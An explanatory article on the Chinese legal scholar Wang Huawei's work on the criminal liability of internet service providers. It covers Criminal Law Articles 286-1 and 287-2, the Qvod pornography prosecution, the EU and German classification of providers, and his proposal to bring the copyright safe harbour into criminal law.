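# Wang Huawei on the Criminal Liability of Internet Service Providers and Platforms

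## Wang Huawei and the Chinese law he writes about

Wang Huawei (王华伟) is a Chinese scholar of criminal law at Peking University. He mainly studies when internet service providers, which carry, cache or store other people's data, are criminally liable for what their users do. Suppose users of an online storage service upload pornographic videos and thousands of strangers download them. The uploaders are scattered and hard to trace, so the prosecutor charges the company. The company didn't make or upload the videos, but it ran the servers, could have deleted the files, and may have earned money from the traffic. The court must decide whether the company spread pornography, helped others spread it, broke a separate duty to keep such material off its service, or committed no crime.

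Prosecutors turn to the intermediary company because the people directly responsible are often difficult to identify, as Wang (2019) points out in *Die strafrechtliche Verantwortlichkeit von Internet-Service-Providern*. Chinese law calls this intermediary a "network service provider" (网络服务提供者). In the legal literature, the term covers anyone who gives users access to the internet or who carries, caches, stores or supplies content on it, including both telecoms carriers and video sites.

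### Career and writings

Wang took his first law degree in Beijing in 2011 and then trained in both the Chinese and German legal systems. In 2016, when he published his first article on providers, he was a doctoral student at Peking University and at the Max Planck Institute for Foreign and International Criminal Law in Freiburg, Germany. His German supervisor was Ulrich Sieber, an authority on computer crime, and Wang translated two of Sieber's articles into Chinese. According to Peking University Law School's *Assistant Professor Wang Huawei, Criminal Law*, he received a doctorate from Peking in 2017 and one from Freiburg in 2018, was a postdoctoral researcher at Peking from July 2018 to August 2020, and became an assistant professor there in September 2020. The school's page lists none of his publications after 2020, so his rank may have changed since.

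His main writings on providers are these:

- **2016.** Wang (2016), in *网络服务提供者的刑法责任比较研究* ("A Comparative Study of Criminal Liability of Internet Service Providers"), argues for sorting providers by what they technically do with data, as German and EU law do.
- **2017.** A commentary in the *Journal of National Prosecutors College* takes up the case of Qvod (快播, Kuaibo), a company that made video-player software.
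- **2019.** The German book, his Freiburg dissertation, compares the two countries. Its cover text offers German law as a template for a uniform system of exemptions, and Chinese law as an example of more active legislation against cybercrime.
- **2019.** An article in *Law Review* examines the idea of treating an aider as a perpetrator in cyberspace.
- **2019.** Wang (2019), in *避風港原則的刑法教義學理論建構* ("The Theoretical Construction of Safe Harbor Principle in Criminal Law Doctrine"), brings into criminal law the safe harbour, a rule that frees a provider from liability for users' content if it meets set conditions.
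- **2020.** Wang (2020), in *Deconstruction and Reconstruction of Neutral Help Behavior*, rejects any single defence of "neutral assistance", meaning ordinary professional conduct that also helps a criminal, and proposes several criteria instead.
- **2020.** A further article, in *Peking University Law Review*, follows the development of platform liability in Germany and draws lessons from it.

The listed articles do not consistently favour the industry. The 2016 article and the safe-harbour article would narrow providers' liability, but the article on neutral assistance rejects a general excuse that other scholars had offered providers.

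### The two offences of 2015

Before 2015, China's Criminal Law had no article written specifically for providers. Courts used the general offences of spreading or expressing forbidden content, and the country's highest court and highest prosecuting office issued interpretations on the subject in 2004 and 2010. On 29 August 2015, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, adopted the Ninth Amendment to the Criminal Law, which took effect on 1 November 2015. NPC Observer's *Amendment (IX) to the Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* gives the vote as 153 to 2, with 4 abstentions, after three rounds of deliberation. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC), a United States government body, reproduces the enacted Chinese text from the legislature's website in *Ninth Amendment to the Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China*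 (2015).

Article 286-1 created the crime of refusing to fulfil information-network security management obligations. In the enacted wording, a provider commits it by failing to perform the security management duties that laws and administrative regulations lay down, and by refusing to make corrections after a supervisory department has ordered corrective measures, where one of four things follows:

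1. illegal information spreads on a large scale;
2. user information leaks, with serious consequences;
3. evidence in a criminal case disappears, and the circumstances are serious;
4. other serious circumstances exist.

The penalty is up to three years' imprisonment, short-term detention or public surveillance (a sentence served in the community), together with a fine, or a fine alone.

A prosecutor must therefore prove five elements: a provider, a legal duty that it failed to perform, an official order, a refusal, and a harmful result. The first is loose because the article does not define a provider. The second depends on texts outside the Criminal Law. "Laws" come from the legislature and "administrative regulations" from the State Council, China's central government, so a rule issued by a single ministry should not be enough by itself. Criminal lawyers call an offence that depends on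 outside texts in this way a blank offence. 程 (2026), in *论信息网络安全管理义务的刑法评价及类型化展开*, blames this structure for the article's rare use in its first decade, which has led scholars to call it a "zombie clause".

The order and the refusal set this crime apart from a simple failure to moderate content. When Wang quoted the article in 2016, his wording differed from the enacted text. In his version, the department "notifies" (通知) the provider rather than "orders" (责令) it, and the third result requires serious obstruction of the pursuit of crime rather than only serious circumstances. He was probably quoting a draft. The first difference matters to a defendant because an order is more formal than a notice, so a company that ignored an informal warning can argue that nobody ordered it to do anything.

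Lei Jianbin, a deputy head of the criminal-law office in the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission, explained the article at a seminar in November 2015. Zhejiang Online (2015) reported his view that a provider which knows of its customers' crimes and colludes in them is a joint offender under the ordinary rules, and that Article 286-1 deals mainly with a provider that does not know. Lei presented this as his personal opinion, and it binds no court. But it does explain why the article requires an official order, which takes the place of knowledge. After an order, a company knows what the authorities require even if it does not know what is on its disks.

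Article 287-2, the crime of aiding information-network criminal activity, covers the provider that does know, though anyone can commit it. Another person must use an information network to commit a crime, and the defendant must clearly know this (明知, which China Law & Practice's *Legislation roundup* (2015) translates as "well aware"). The defendant must also supply help, which may be technical support such as internet access, server hosting, online storage or data transmission, or a service such as advertising or payment settlement. Finally, the circumstances must be serious. The maximum sentence is again three years' imprisonment. A court can instead impose short-term detention, and it can add a fine to either sentence or impose a fine alone, but it cannot impose public surveillance.

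Both articles end with the same two paragraphs. If a company commits the offence, the court fines it and also punishes the managers and other staff directly responsible. If the conduct is also another crime, the court convicts under the provision with the heavier penalty.

### Act, duty, intent and participation

Wang opens his book with a German prosecution that depended on nearly all the basic concepts. The defendant managed the German subsidiary of CompuServe, an American online service. The subsidiary gave German customers access to the parent company's data stores, which contained some illegal pornography. In 1998 a Munich court convicted him of making the pornography publicly accessible, but a higher Munich court acquitted him the following year. It held that he was not a co-perpetrator, because the subsidiary was wholly subordinate to its parent. It also held that he was not an aider,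 because his failure to act had not caused the crime and he had no established duty to act, and that he lacked intent.

Criminal lawyers distinguish an act from an omission. Wang reports that, on the prevailing Chinese view, a person acts by doing what the law prohibits and omits by not doing what the law commands when able to do it. He finds this definition of little use because it only describes a case that has already been classified. His example is refusing by force to pay tax. The violence is active, but he considers the crime an omission because the wrong lies mainly in not paying. Storage is hard to classify for the same reason. One can describe the company in the opening example as distributing videos (an act) or as leaving them in place (an omission), and its servers do exactly the same thing either way.

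The choice matters because an omission is a crime only for someone with a duty to act. A passer-by who sees an illegal poster, for example, has no duty to tear it down. Wang thinks the hardest problem in the field is deciding how far a provider's duty to supervise and control extends. His book considers four possible grounds for such a duty: a statute, the provider's own earlier dangerous conduct, a responsibility to protect the interest at stake, and control over a source of danger. Scholars disagree about which of these grounds holds. Ouyang (2018), in *The Criminal Imputation of Copyright Infringement in the Network Environment*, relies on the provider's earlier dangerous conduct and concludes that a provider that fails to delete pirated works or cut the links to them can be guilty of aiding by omission.

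Under Chinese law, a person commits a crime intentionally if they know that their conduct will cause a harmful result and either want or accept that result. The knowledge requirement is hard to apply to providers. Every large storage company knows that some of its users break the law, but few know that a particular file is illegal before someone tells them. Article 287-2 uses the words "clearly knows" without specifying which of these kinds of knowledge a court should require.

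An accomplice, such as an aider, contributes to an offence that somebody else, the principal, commits. German law normally punishes the aider more lightly than the principal. Chinese law, in Wang's account, classifies participants both by role (organiser, perpetrator, instigator or aider) and by the weight of their contribution (main, secondary or coerced). Secondary and coerced participants receive lighter sentences, whatever their role, so an aider whose help mattered most can receive a heavier sentence than the person who carried out the crime. The aider's guilt still depends on the principal's wrong, so a company cannot be guilty of aiding if no user has committed a wrong that meets the conditions of the offence.

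### Why Wang reinterprets the statute

Wang criticizes both articles but does not ask the legislature to repeal them. He argues that Article 286-1 should distinguish types of provider instead of listing four types of result, and that Article 287-2 may violate proportionality because it attaches one penalty to very different services. He describes his position as one of criminal-law doctrine (教义学, in German *Dogmatik*), which systematically interprets the law as it stands rather than proposing new statutes. On this view, finding a provision's faults shows the interpreter where a vague word needs a more exact meaning, and theory can supply categories that the statute lacks. The book takes the same approach to Article 287-2. Wang calls such legislation a double-edged sword, declines to judge it good or bad, and recommends a restrictive reading as the realistic course.

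The approach appeals to anyone facing trial because a judge can adopt a narrower reading in the next case, whereas repeal has to wait for the legislature. Its weakness is that the German categories Wang borrows, which had statutory force in Germany when he wrote, are only a scholar's proposal in China, so a court that prefers the broad reading is free to keep it.

### Three routes to a conviction

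The prosecutor in the opening example has three routes. The first is to charge the company as a principal in the same type of crime as its users. In 2016, a court convicted Qvod in this way of disseminating pornographic materials for profit (Chen, 2018, *Boundary of criminal responsibility of internet service providers*). This route carries the greatest risk for the people who run a company, since the sentence in especially serious cases ranges from ten years' imprisonment to life.

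The second is to charge the company as an accomplice. Ouyang takes this view of a provider that knowingly supplies technical services to copyright criminals. But an accomplice's liability depends on a principal offender, and online there may not be one. Many offences in Chinese law require a certain amount or degree of seriousness. Wang argues that if ten thousand users each share a handful of files, each may stay below the threshold even though the total harm is great. Wang also argues that the platform may not share a common intent with the users, since it has usually never communicated with any of them.

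The third route is to use one of the two new offences. Article 286-1 requires no crime by a user, only the duty, the order, the refusal and the result. Wang reads Article 287-2 as meant to close the gap left by the thresholds by making the helper's conduct a crime in its own right, so that more helpers are liable but each faces a milder penalty. The text only partly supports this reading, because it still refers to another person who commits a "crime", which leaves open whether ten thousand users who each fall below the threshold have committed one. A helper who already qualifies as an accomplice to a more serious crime may also not receive the milder penalty, because the article's final paragraph requires the court to apply whichever provision is heavier.

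## Sorting providers by technical function: the Qvod case

Whichever charge the prosecutor chooses, the court will probably have to decide how much the company should have done about its users' files. Wang argues in his 2016 article that the answer depends on the type of provider, because the term "network service provider" covers companies with very different power over data. One may carry a video along a cable in a fraction of a second, while another keeps it on its own disks for a year. Chinese legislators, courts and scholars had mostly discussed the liability of providers in general, which Wang considers an important reason why its limits were so uncertain. He wants courts to identify the type of provider before deciding what it had to do.

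### Four types from German and EU law

Wang takes his types from two laws in force when he wrote. The European Union's Electronic Commerce Directive of 2000 exempts three kinds of service from liability on certain conditions. Germany's Telemedia Act of 2007 largely follows the directive but adds providers of their own content, who get no exemption.

| Type | What it does | When it escapes liability for illegal material |
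|---|---|---|
| Content provider | Offers its own material | No special exemption; the general law applies |
| Access provider | Carries users' data or connects users to the network | It did not start the transmission, choose the recipient, or select or alter the data |
| Caching provider | Makes automatic, temporary copies to speed up delivery to later users | It leaves the data unaltered, follows the rules on access and updating, does not interfere with the lawful collection of usage data, and promptly removes its copy on learning that the original has gone or that an authority has ordered removal |
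| Storage provider | Keeps data at a user's request | It does not know of the illegal material, or removes or blocks it promptly on finding out |

A storage provider loses its exemption if the user acts under its authority or control. Under German law, a provider also loses the access exemption if it deliberately joins a user in breaking the law.

Wang sees a common principle behind these conditions, that the closer a provider is to a piece of information, the sooner it becomes liable for it. He quotes this from a German textbook and concedes that no statute states it, but the rules are consistent with it. An access provider may know that illegal material is passing through its cables and still be exempt, whereas a storage provider with the same knowledge has to act.

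Both laws also rule out a general monitoring duty, which would require providers to check all traffic or stored content for illegality without a specific prompt. Without this rule, the storage exemption would offer little protection, because a prosecutor could always argue that a company would have known what was on its disks if it had searched them properly.

### Wang's reasons for limiting liability

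Wang's technical argument comes from his supervisor, Ulrich Sieber, who wrote in 1999 that carriers cannot check content in transit because there is too much data and much of it is encrypted. Effective filtering would require complete control of the network and a ban on encryption, which Sieber considered unthinkable in a constitutional democracy. He thought control was realistic mainly at the two ends of a transmission, on the user's computer and on the server, which usually stores the data unencrypted.

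This supports the exemption for access providers much better than the one for storage providers. If a storage company can inspect its disks, exempting it from doing so requires a different argument. Wang appeals to freedom of information, citing the German constitution's protection of free expression and its ban on censorship. He also argues that heavy duties would set providers against their users and the state against providers, when all three need to cooperate against online crime. He bases this claim on other scholars' opinions and offers no data.

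### Wang's criticism of the Chinese rules

China's nearest equivalent in 2016 was a set of provisions that the Ministry of Public Security issued in 2005, which list internet access, data centres, information services and places to go online. Wang welcomes the attempt to differentiate but finds that the categories overlap. A data centre may sell connections, caching, storage and web design together. A State Council measure of 2000 defines an "information service" as providing information to users over the internet. That definition covers almost anything online and does not separate a company's own material from other people's. The last category covers internet cafés, which Wang does not count as providers because they only rent out connections they buy from someone else.

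He traces the overlap to the ministry's decision to sort companies by business model, which changes often, instead of by technical function. He similarly criticizes the 2000 measure's distinction between commercial and non-commercial services, because many companies offer a service for free and earn money from it later by other means.

Chinese rules also took the opposite approach to monitoring. The 2000 measure requires information services to guarantee that the content they provide is legal. Under a 2012 decision of the national legislature's Standing Committee, providers must strengthen their management of what users publish and, on finding forbidden material, stop transmitting it, remove it, keep records and report it. Wang reads these texts as imposing a general and active duty to monitor, and objects that they do not specify how a company should monitor or how far it must go. The 2012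 instruction to manage users' information applies whether or not the provider has found anything, though a defendant could argue for a narrower reading because the other steps apply only after forbidden material is found. Wang thinks the undifferentiated offences of 2015 did not improve matters.

Chinese copyright law already classified providers by function. The State Council's 2006 regulations on online copyright set separate exemptions for access, caching, storage, and search and linking. Wang regrets that criminal legislators and courts paid little attention to this classification.

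Criminal lawyers had proposed simpler schemes. Some distinguished only access providers from content providers, as the legislature's criminal-law office did when it explained Article 286-1. Wang objects that this leaves out storage, which he expected to become more important. Others added "platforms" as a third type. This still omits storage as a separate type, and Wang thinks "platform" is too vague to be a basic category, because a platform may provide a connection, its own content, storage space or a mixture of these.

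EU legislators have since kept Wang's types of provider and given "platform" a legal meaning. The Digital Services Act of 2022 retains the exemptions for carriage, caching and hosting in Articles 4 to 6 and the ban on general monitoring in Article 8. It defines an online platform as a hosting service that also spreads users' information to the public, which makes platforms a subtype of Wang's storage providers. It imposes extra duties on platforms, with the heaviest on the largest. In 2024 Germany replaced its Telemedia Act with its own Digital Services Act, which mainly provides for enforcing the EU regulation.

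### How Qvod delivered its videos

The best-known Chinese prosecution of a provider involved a company that did several of these things at once. Shenzhen QVOD Technology ran a video network that combined two systems, which Gao (高, 2017), in *论P2P共享服务提供者的刑事责任* ("On the Criminal Liability of P2P Sharing Service Providers"), reconstructs from the judgments. One was peer-to-peer sharing, in which users download files from each other's computers:

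1. A website operator used Qvod's free server program to generate an identifying code for a video, and posted a link containing the code.
2. Qvod's tracker, a server that helps users find each other, recorded the operator's network address.
3. When a viewer clicked the link, the Qvod player sent the code to the tracker and obtained the addresses of online users who had the file.
4. The player downloaded the video from those users.

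The other system was caching. Qvod placed more than 1,000 cache servers with telecoms carriers around the country. Once a video had enough clicks, a scheduling server instructed a well-placed cache server to fetch and store a copy. Gao gives 20 clicks in seven days as an example of the threshold, while Wu Shenkuo and He Luting (2019), in *网络缓存的法律认定及其规制* ("The Legal Characterisation and Regulation of Network Caching"), put it at 50 a week, based on the defendants' answers at trial. When another viewer wanted the video, the scheduler checked the cache first, because downloading from other users was usually slower.

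In late 2013 the technical department changed how the cache stored files. Each server kept 32-megabyte fragments instead of whole videos, and the system reassembled the fragments when a user played a video. The appeal ruling, which Wu and He quote, found that the chief executive, Wang Xin, had approved the change to avoid legal risks from pirated and obscene videos.

### The prosecution and sentences

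The authorities raided Qvod's offices in April 2014, well before the two new offences took effect, and prosecutors relied on the older offence of disseminating obscene materials for profit. Police extracted 29,841 video files from four cache servers and classified 21,251 of them, about 71%, as obscene. These files show that the company's own machines held a great deal of pornography, though four servers out of more than 1,000 cannot establish the proportion across the whole network.

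The court streamed the first hearing on 7 January 2016 to more than a million viewers, according to Sixth Tone's *Streaming App CEO Sentenced to 42 Months for Lewd Content* (2016). Wang Xin argued that his company had only provided technology. At the second hearing in September, he and three other executives pleaded guilty. On 13 September the Haidian District People's Court in Beijing sentenced Wang Xin to three years and six months in prison and fined him 1 million yuan, then about $150,000. *Executives jailed over online pornography videos* (Cao, 2016) reports that the other three also received prison terms of at least three years, with fines of 200,000 to 500,000 yuan, and that the company had to pay 10 million yuan.

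The court found that the executives knew about the pornography, chose not to intervene and profited from advertising. It also held that they had "a duty to use their technical skills to examine uploaded content". This comes close to the general monitoring duty that Wang wanted Chinese law to avoid.

### Act or omission

According to Gao, the trial court treated the case mainly as an omission. It found that statutes, regulations and ministry rules gave Qvod a duty to prevent the spread of obscene material, and that Qvod could have fulfilled this duty by using software or human reviewers to screen videos when users requested them or when the system cached them. But the court held that in caching obscene videos, Qvod had itself displayed them online by fetching, storing and supplying them, which made the company a principal and not a neutral helper.

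The appeal court upheld the conviction and found both an act and an omission. The act was running a sharing service that placed no limits on uploaders and a cache that selected files only by popularity. The omission was failing to supervise content, even after several administrative penalties. The court reasoned that because peer-to-peer technology is easily used for pornography and piracy, a company using it must take care in proportion to that risk.

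Most of the academic dispute concerns the cache. Zhang Mingkai, a criminal-law scholar, agreed with the trial court that fetching and supplying the videos made Qvod a principal. Zhou Guangquan, another criminal-law scholar, called caching the central conduct in the case. Fan Jun, a vice-president of the trial court, described the caching as conscious and active, noting that the seized servers held very little besides obscene and pirated videos.

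Wu and He reject this. In their view, a person disseminates something in the legal sense only if their purpose is to spread it, and a cache merely transmits data. Qvod's algorithm applied the same popularity rule to every file and could not distinguish lawful videos from obscene ones. Wu and He compare the cache to company books that record only the illegal business, which would give an investigator who saw nothing else a false picture of the whole. They still argue that Qvod neglected its security management duties, because it could have detected known illegal videos automatically from their digital fingerprints, or at least required users to register under their real names.

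Their argument is persuasive about any individual file, which probably nobody at Qvod chose, but weaker about the system as a whole. People can intend the foreseeable results of a rule they set, and the decision to break videos into fragments suggests that management had considered these results. If the appeal court was right about the motive, the company responded to the risk by changing how it stored the files instead of removing them.

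### The four types applied to Qvod

Wang's 2016 article does not discuss Qvod, so what follows illustrates his scheme and is not his own verdict on the case.

The sharing system fits Wang's scheme badly. Qvod's tracker directed one user to another but did not carry or store the videos. This resembles a search engine or a link, and Wang's four types do not include search. Chen Hongbing (2019), in *网络服务商的刑事责任边界* ("The Boundary of Criminal Liability of Internet Service Providers"), also starts from Qvod and proposes four types, but replaces the content type with search and linking. On this point his list suits the case better, and it follows China's copyright regulations.

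Qvod's cache servers seem to fit the caching type, but whether they are exempt depends on whether a court applies the directive's text or Wang's summary of the rule. Under the directive, a caching provider must remove a copy when it learns that the original is gone or that an authority has ordered removal. Knowing that the file is illegal doesn't by itself end the exemption, so Qvod could have known what it was caching and remained exempt while the originals were still online. Wang summarises the rule for caching and storage together, saying that providers of both are generally exempt if they do not know of the illegal content or remove it promptly on finding out. Under that summary, Qvod's knowledge would count against it.

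A court could also decide that the machines were not caches. The exemption covers temporary copies made only to make transmission more efficient. If Qvod's copies remained available after the original uploaders had gone offline, the company was in effect storing videos, and the storage rule would apply. The court would then have to decide what Qvod knew. Gao points out that the Chinese courts accepted knowledge that the system contained many obscene videos as enough, whereas an American appeal court in the Napster music-sharing case required knowledge of specific infringing material. The ban on general monitoring supports the stricter test, because if general awareness of illegal content were enough, a storage company would have to search everything to stay exempt.

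The label "content provider" fits Qvod least well, because the videos came from users. The trial court nevertheless classed Qvod as an information service provider, not merely a platform provider. Wang had criticised the term "information service" because it does not distinguish a company's own material from other people's.

### Services with several functions

Wang's scheme can deal with many mixed services because he adopts the German view that classification applies to a particular activity, not to the company. Tencent, for example, carries private messages and publishes news, so a court can treat it as an access provider for the messages and a content provider for the news. Wu and He, who use Tencent as an example, likewise classify conduct instead of companies, but they distinguish only between services that help users exchange information and services that supply their own.

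Qvod is more difficult because a single click could involve the tracker, other users and the cache. Gao thinks the courts should have assessed sharing and caching separately, since Qvod had much more control over its cache than over its users' computers. He contrasts the judgments with a Taiwanese decision on Kuro, a music-sharing service. The court there first established that Kuro ran a central index of its users' files, and then identified four moments at which filtering was possible:

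- when a user sent a search to the index;
- when the index returned the results;
- when the user requested a file from another user;
- when the other user sent it.

The Beijing courts, Gao complains, found only that Qvod could have blocked keywords, without saying at what stage or in which system.

Separate assessment makes it harder to convict a company for one service because of what it did in another. But each part may look harmless even when the combination is harmful. Qvod's sharing system brought in videos from unscreened users, and its cache then made the most popular videos faster to watch. The appeal court took this combination into account but did not explain which obligations belonged to which part.

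More recent work moves away from technical function. Cheng (程) sorts duties instead of providers. Some duties carry over from the offline world, some arise because a platform's algorithms and rules create or greatly increase a risk, and some follow from exclusive control of essential resources. Under this approach, Qvod's click threshold would matter a great deal, because it determined which videos reached viewers fastest. The directive's caching rule, by contrast, sets no condition on how a provider chooses what to copy.

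## The safe harbour and the offence of refusing to fulfil security obligations

Classifying a provider limits its criminal liability only if the law gives that type of provider an exemption. When Wang proposed his classification in 2016, German law applied such exemptions to criminal charges as well as civil claims, but China's version covered only copyright. In a 2019 article in *Peking University Law Journal* (中外法学), Wang argues that Chinese criminal courts should apply the safe harbour too.

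Wang describes providers' criminal liability in China as structurally unbalanced. He thinks this imbalance may hold back the internet industry and that it violates the unity of the legal order, the principle that branches of law should not contradict one another. For example, suppose a storage company unknowingly hosts a pirated film and removes it promptly when the copyright owner complains. Copyright law may free the company from paying damages, so it would be strange if a criminal court could still imprison its managers over the same film.

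### From copyright to criminal law

The safe harbour began in section 512 of the American Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. The section covers data transmission, caching, storage at a user's request, and tools for finding information, such as search engines. For storage, it works mainly through notices in which a copyright owner tells the company which file infringes. A company that promptly removes the file owes no damages. It loses this protection if it already knew of the infringement and left the file in place, or if the infringement was obvious, a limit lawyers call the red-flag rule.

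Articles 20 to 23 of China's 2006 copyright regulations follow the American model. Yao Zhiwei, in *公法阴影下的避风港* ("The Safe Harbour in the Shadow of Public Law"), also traces Article 36 of China's former Tort Liability Law to that model. Article 36 extended notice and removal from copyright to online civil wrongs in general.

In 2016, Wang left open whether the copyright exemptions could apply to crimes. By 2019, a comparison of American and German law had persuaded him that they should, in an adapted form. They have to be adapted because copyright owners lose money from infringement and so search for copies and send notices, but nobody owns the public interest that a ban on pornography protects, so officials or members of the public have to report the material. Most crimes also require intent, which already protects a company that knew nothing. The more useful parts of the safe harbour in criminal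 law are therefore the protection for a company that removes material promptly and the absence of any duty to search for it.

Dai Xin (2023), in *作为法律技术的安全港规则* ("Safe Harbor Rules as Legal Technology"), treats safe harbours as a general legal technique. An authority imposes a broad restriction and then specifies a limited, conditional way to comply with it, so that people know in advance how to avoid liability. Defined this way, the technique isn't limited to civil law. But it requires an authority to set the conditions, and no Chinese authority has set them for crimes in general.

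### Two steps and two German models

In Wang's first step, a court assesses the provider under the rules outside criminal law, with the safe harbour as the main standard, before it considers criminal liability. In the second step, the exemption rules and their procedure become part of the general theory of crime, and the court uses them to interpret each offence. This narrows both the provider's objective duty and the state of mind that the prosecutor must prove. For example, a storage company could have a duty to remove identified files but not to search every disk. The prosecutor could also have to prove that the company knew about those files, and knowledge that some users break the law would not be enough.

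The two steps resemble two models from a German debate that Wang described in 2016. German lawyers disagreed about how the exemptions in the Telemedia Act related to the criminal code:

- **The pre-filter model.** A court applies the exemptions first and turns to the criminal code only if the provider fails to qualify. The German legislature's own explanatory papers used the image of a filter.
- **The integration model.** A court considers the exemptions while examining the elements of the particular offence. Supporters disagree about where they belong. Some place them in the definition of the offence, others in the interpretation of the provider's duty, and a few in the assessment of personal blame.

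Critics of the filter object that a court cannot apply an exemption in isolation, because the exact meaning of words such as "knowledge" depends on the offence charged. The court may also have to examine the same point twice. Wang reports that the filter had long been the more popular model, but that scholars and courts were moving towards integration. He sees little practical difference between the two models, since the exemptions limit liability under both.

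That is probably true of most cases, but the models can produce different results when someone makes a mistake. Suppose an engineer orders the deletion of an illegal file and wrongly believes that the command worked. Under integration, a court can treat this as a mistake about an element of the offence, which excludes intent. Under a pure filter, the company fails the condition because it has not removed the file, and it is unclear where the engineer's honest belief should count. Wang's combination avoids this problem if a company that fails the first step can still use the second.

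### The conflict between private and public law

Yao shows that Chinese private law exempts providers from reviewing what users post, while public law expressly requires them to review it. This conflicts with the premise of the argument from unity, that the law outside criminal law is consistent on the question. Yao also finds that the public duty weakens the private exemption, because courts sometimes treat a breach of the public duty as proof of fault in a civil claim. He proposes a "firewall" between the two duties.

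Article 286-1 creates a serious difficulty for Wang because it punishes the breach of duties found in "laws and administrative regulations", most of which belong to public law. A storage company that never checks its users' files may be exempt from liability to a copyright owner and still be in breach of its duties to the state. Punishing it after an official order would be consistent with the public duty but not with the private exemption. A court cannot decide which to follow on the basis of unity alone. Wang needs a further reason to prefer the exemption, such as the freedom of information he relied on in 2016. Chen Hongbing goes further and denies that providers have any general duty to review users' content. In his view, they have only civil and administrative duties to remove material after notice, and criminal liability should be exceptional.

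Zou Yuxiang (2020), in *论网络服务提供者的信息网络安全管理义务* ("On the Information Network Security Management Obligations of Network Service Providers"), starts from the relative independence of criminal wrongfulness, meaning that a breach of administrative law is not automatically a criminal wrong. On this view, the court selects from other laws only those duties that serve the purpose of the offence. Zou complains that earlier attempts to define the duties were detached from Chinese laws and regulations, a criticism that fits a scheme built on German and American exemptions. His approach can narrow the offence without importing a safe harbour, but it depends heavily on how a court describes the purpose of Article 286-1. If the purpose is to stop illegal information from spreading, a duty to monitor would easily pass Zou's test.

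The two positions can be partly reconciled. Zhang Fengming (2023), in *论"一般违法性"的法理定位与教义学功能* ("On the Jurisprudential Position and Doctrinal Function of 'General Unlawfulness'"), argues that a court should first decide whether conduct is wrongful under its own branch of law, and then check whether any other branch justifies it. A court could use Zou's selection of duties at the first step and consider the safe harbour at the second. That would reverse Wang's order and require him to show that the safe harbour justifies the provider's conduct, rather than only exempting the provider from damages.

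### How the 2019 interpretation defines the offence

In the year Wang's article appeared, China's highest court and highest prosecuting office issued a joint interpretation that made Article 286-1 much more specific. China Justice Observer's *Interpretation on Several Issues concerning the Application of Laws in Handling Criminal Cases* (2019) dates it to 21 October 2019, with effect from 1 November. The Supreme People's Court's *Judicial interpretations on several information networks-related crimes issued* (2019) lists the range of providers covered as one of the interpretation's main subjects.

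Article 1 of the interpretation defines "network service provider" by three groups of services:

1. access, computing, storage and transmission, including domain-name services;
2. applications such as publishing, search, messaging, payment, shopping, games, live streaming and app stores;
3. public services supplied over a network, such as electronic government, energy, transport, finance, education and medical care.

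The first group is defined by technical functions similar to Wang's, but the others are defined by line of business, and the third can include a hospital's online service. Wang classified providers to give each type different duties or exemptions, whereas this definition decides only who can commit the offence.

Article 2 requires the order to be in writing and to come from a department with legal responsibility for network security, such as the internet, telecoms or police authorities. Under the article's second paragraph, which Cheng quotes, courts deciding whether a provider refused to comply must consider whether the order had a basis in laws or administrative regulations, whether the measures and deadline it set were clear and reasonable, and whether the provider was able to carry it out.

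Under Article 3, illegal information has spread on a large scale if it reaches any one of several thresholds, including 200 illegal video files, 2,000 other illegal items, distribution to 2,000 user accounts, and 50,000 actual clicks. These numbers are low for a large storage service, so in practice the requirements of an order and a refusal limit the offence more than the thresholds do.

### One storage company in three situations

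Suppose that a user of an invented company, Yunhe Storage, uploads 300 pornographic videos and shares the link publicly.

Yunhe knows nothing about the videos, so the storage exemption applies under Wang's first step and the examination ends. Yunhe is not liable under Article 286-1 either, because no department has issued an order. The safe harbour would help Yunhe only if it faced another charge, such as spreading pornography, and the court were willing to infer knowledge from the general state of its service.

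**A member of the public reports the videos and Yunhe removes them the same day.** Yunhe keeps the exemption because it acted promptly, and again there is no order to refuse. If Yunhe ignored the report, it would lose the exemption but would still not commit the Article 286-1 offence, because a private complaint is not an official order. For this offence, the statute therefore protects Yunhe more than the safe harbour does.

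The result is less certain if the police respond to the report by ordering Yunhe to remove the 300 videos and screen all future uploads. Yunhe deletes the files but installs no filter, and other users upload 250 more videos. Under the safe harbour, Yunhe did enough by removing the material it knew about. But a prosecutor can argue that, under the public-law duty to manage users' information, it obeyed only half of the order. Wang's proposal could change the verdict here, because it gives the court a reason to find that the screening requirement goes beyond what criminal law may enforce.

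**The police order Yunhe in writing to remove the 300 listed videos within three days, and Yunhe does nothing.** Because Yunhe now knows about the files, it loses the exemption by leaving them up, and the court moves on to criminal law. The order has a legal basis, names the files and is easy to carry out. If more than 200 of the videos continue to spread because of the refusal, the offence is probably complete. Wang's second step would still limit the case to the listed videos, so the prosecutor could not add thousands of other files that Yunhe might have found by searching.

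These examples concern only one of the four results in Article 286-1. The safe harbour deals with users' illegal content, so it does not obviously apply when a company mishandles data itself, by leaking its users' personal data or losing evidence that the police need.

### Wu and He's objection to the premise

Wu and He reject the safe harbour altogether. They argue that an exemption presupposes that the provider would otherwise be liable, so the safe harbour implies that a platform passing on users' information disseminates it in the legal sense, or at least helps to do so. They consider this a mistake, for the same reason that they refused to call Qvod's caching dissemination, and hold that a platform that is only a technical intermediary needs no exemption.

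This does not refute Wang's proposal. Legislators can grant an exemption because liability is uncertain, without conceding that it exists, and a company facing prosecution has good reason to want one. Wu and He also cite a 2015 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice declared "Safe Harbour" invalid. That "Safe Harbour" was an arrangement for transferring personal data to the United States and is unrelated to the rule of the same name on providers' liability.

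Wu and He's positive proposal is a stronger challenge. They want platforms to review content actively, but with automatic tools rather than staff judging each item. They compare this to parcel delivery, where Chinese law requires carriers to check what they accept, and many courier companies now do so with scanners instead of opening every parcel. Comparing files with a list of known illegal videos takes far less work than watching them, but it does not resolve Wang's concern about freedom of information. Scanning for explosives is also a more clearly defined task than deciding whether an unfamiliar video or text is illegal. Under Wu and He's approach, Yunhe might be in breach in the first situation, although without an order the breach would still not be a crime under Article 286-1.

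### What the order covers

Cheng complains that courts tend to take the provider's duty directly from the order and treat any failure to follow it as a refusal. In her view, an order can only remind the provider of an existing duty and make it specific, and the court must then check independently that the duty exists, that the provider could fulfil it, and that the breach is connected with the harm.

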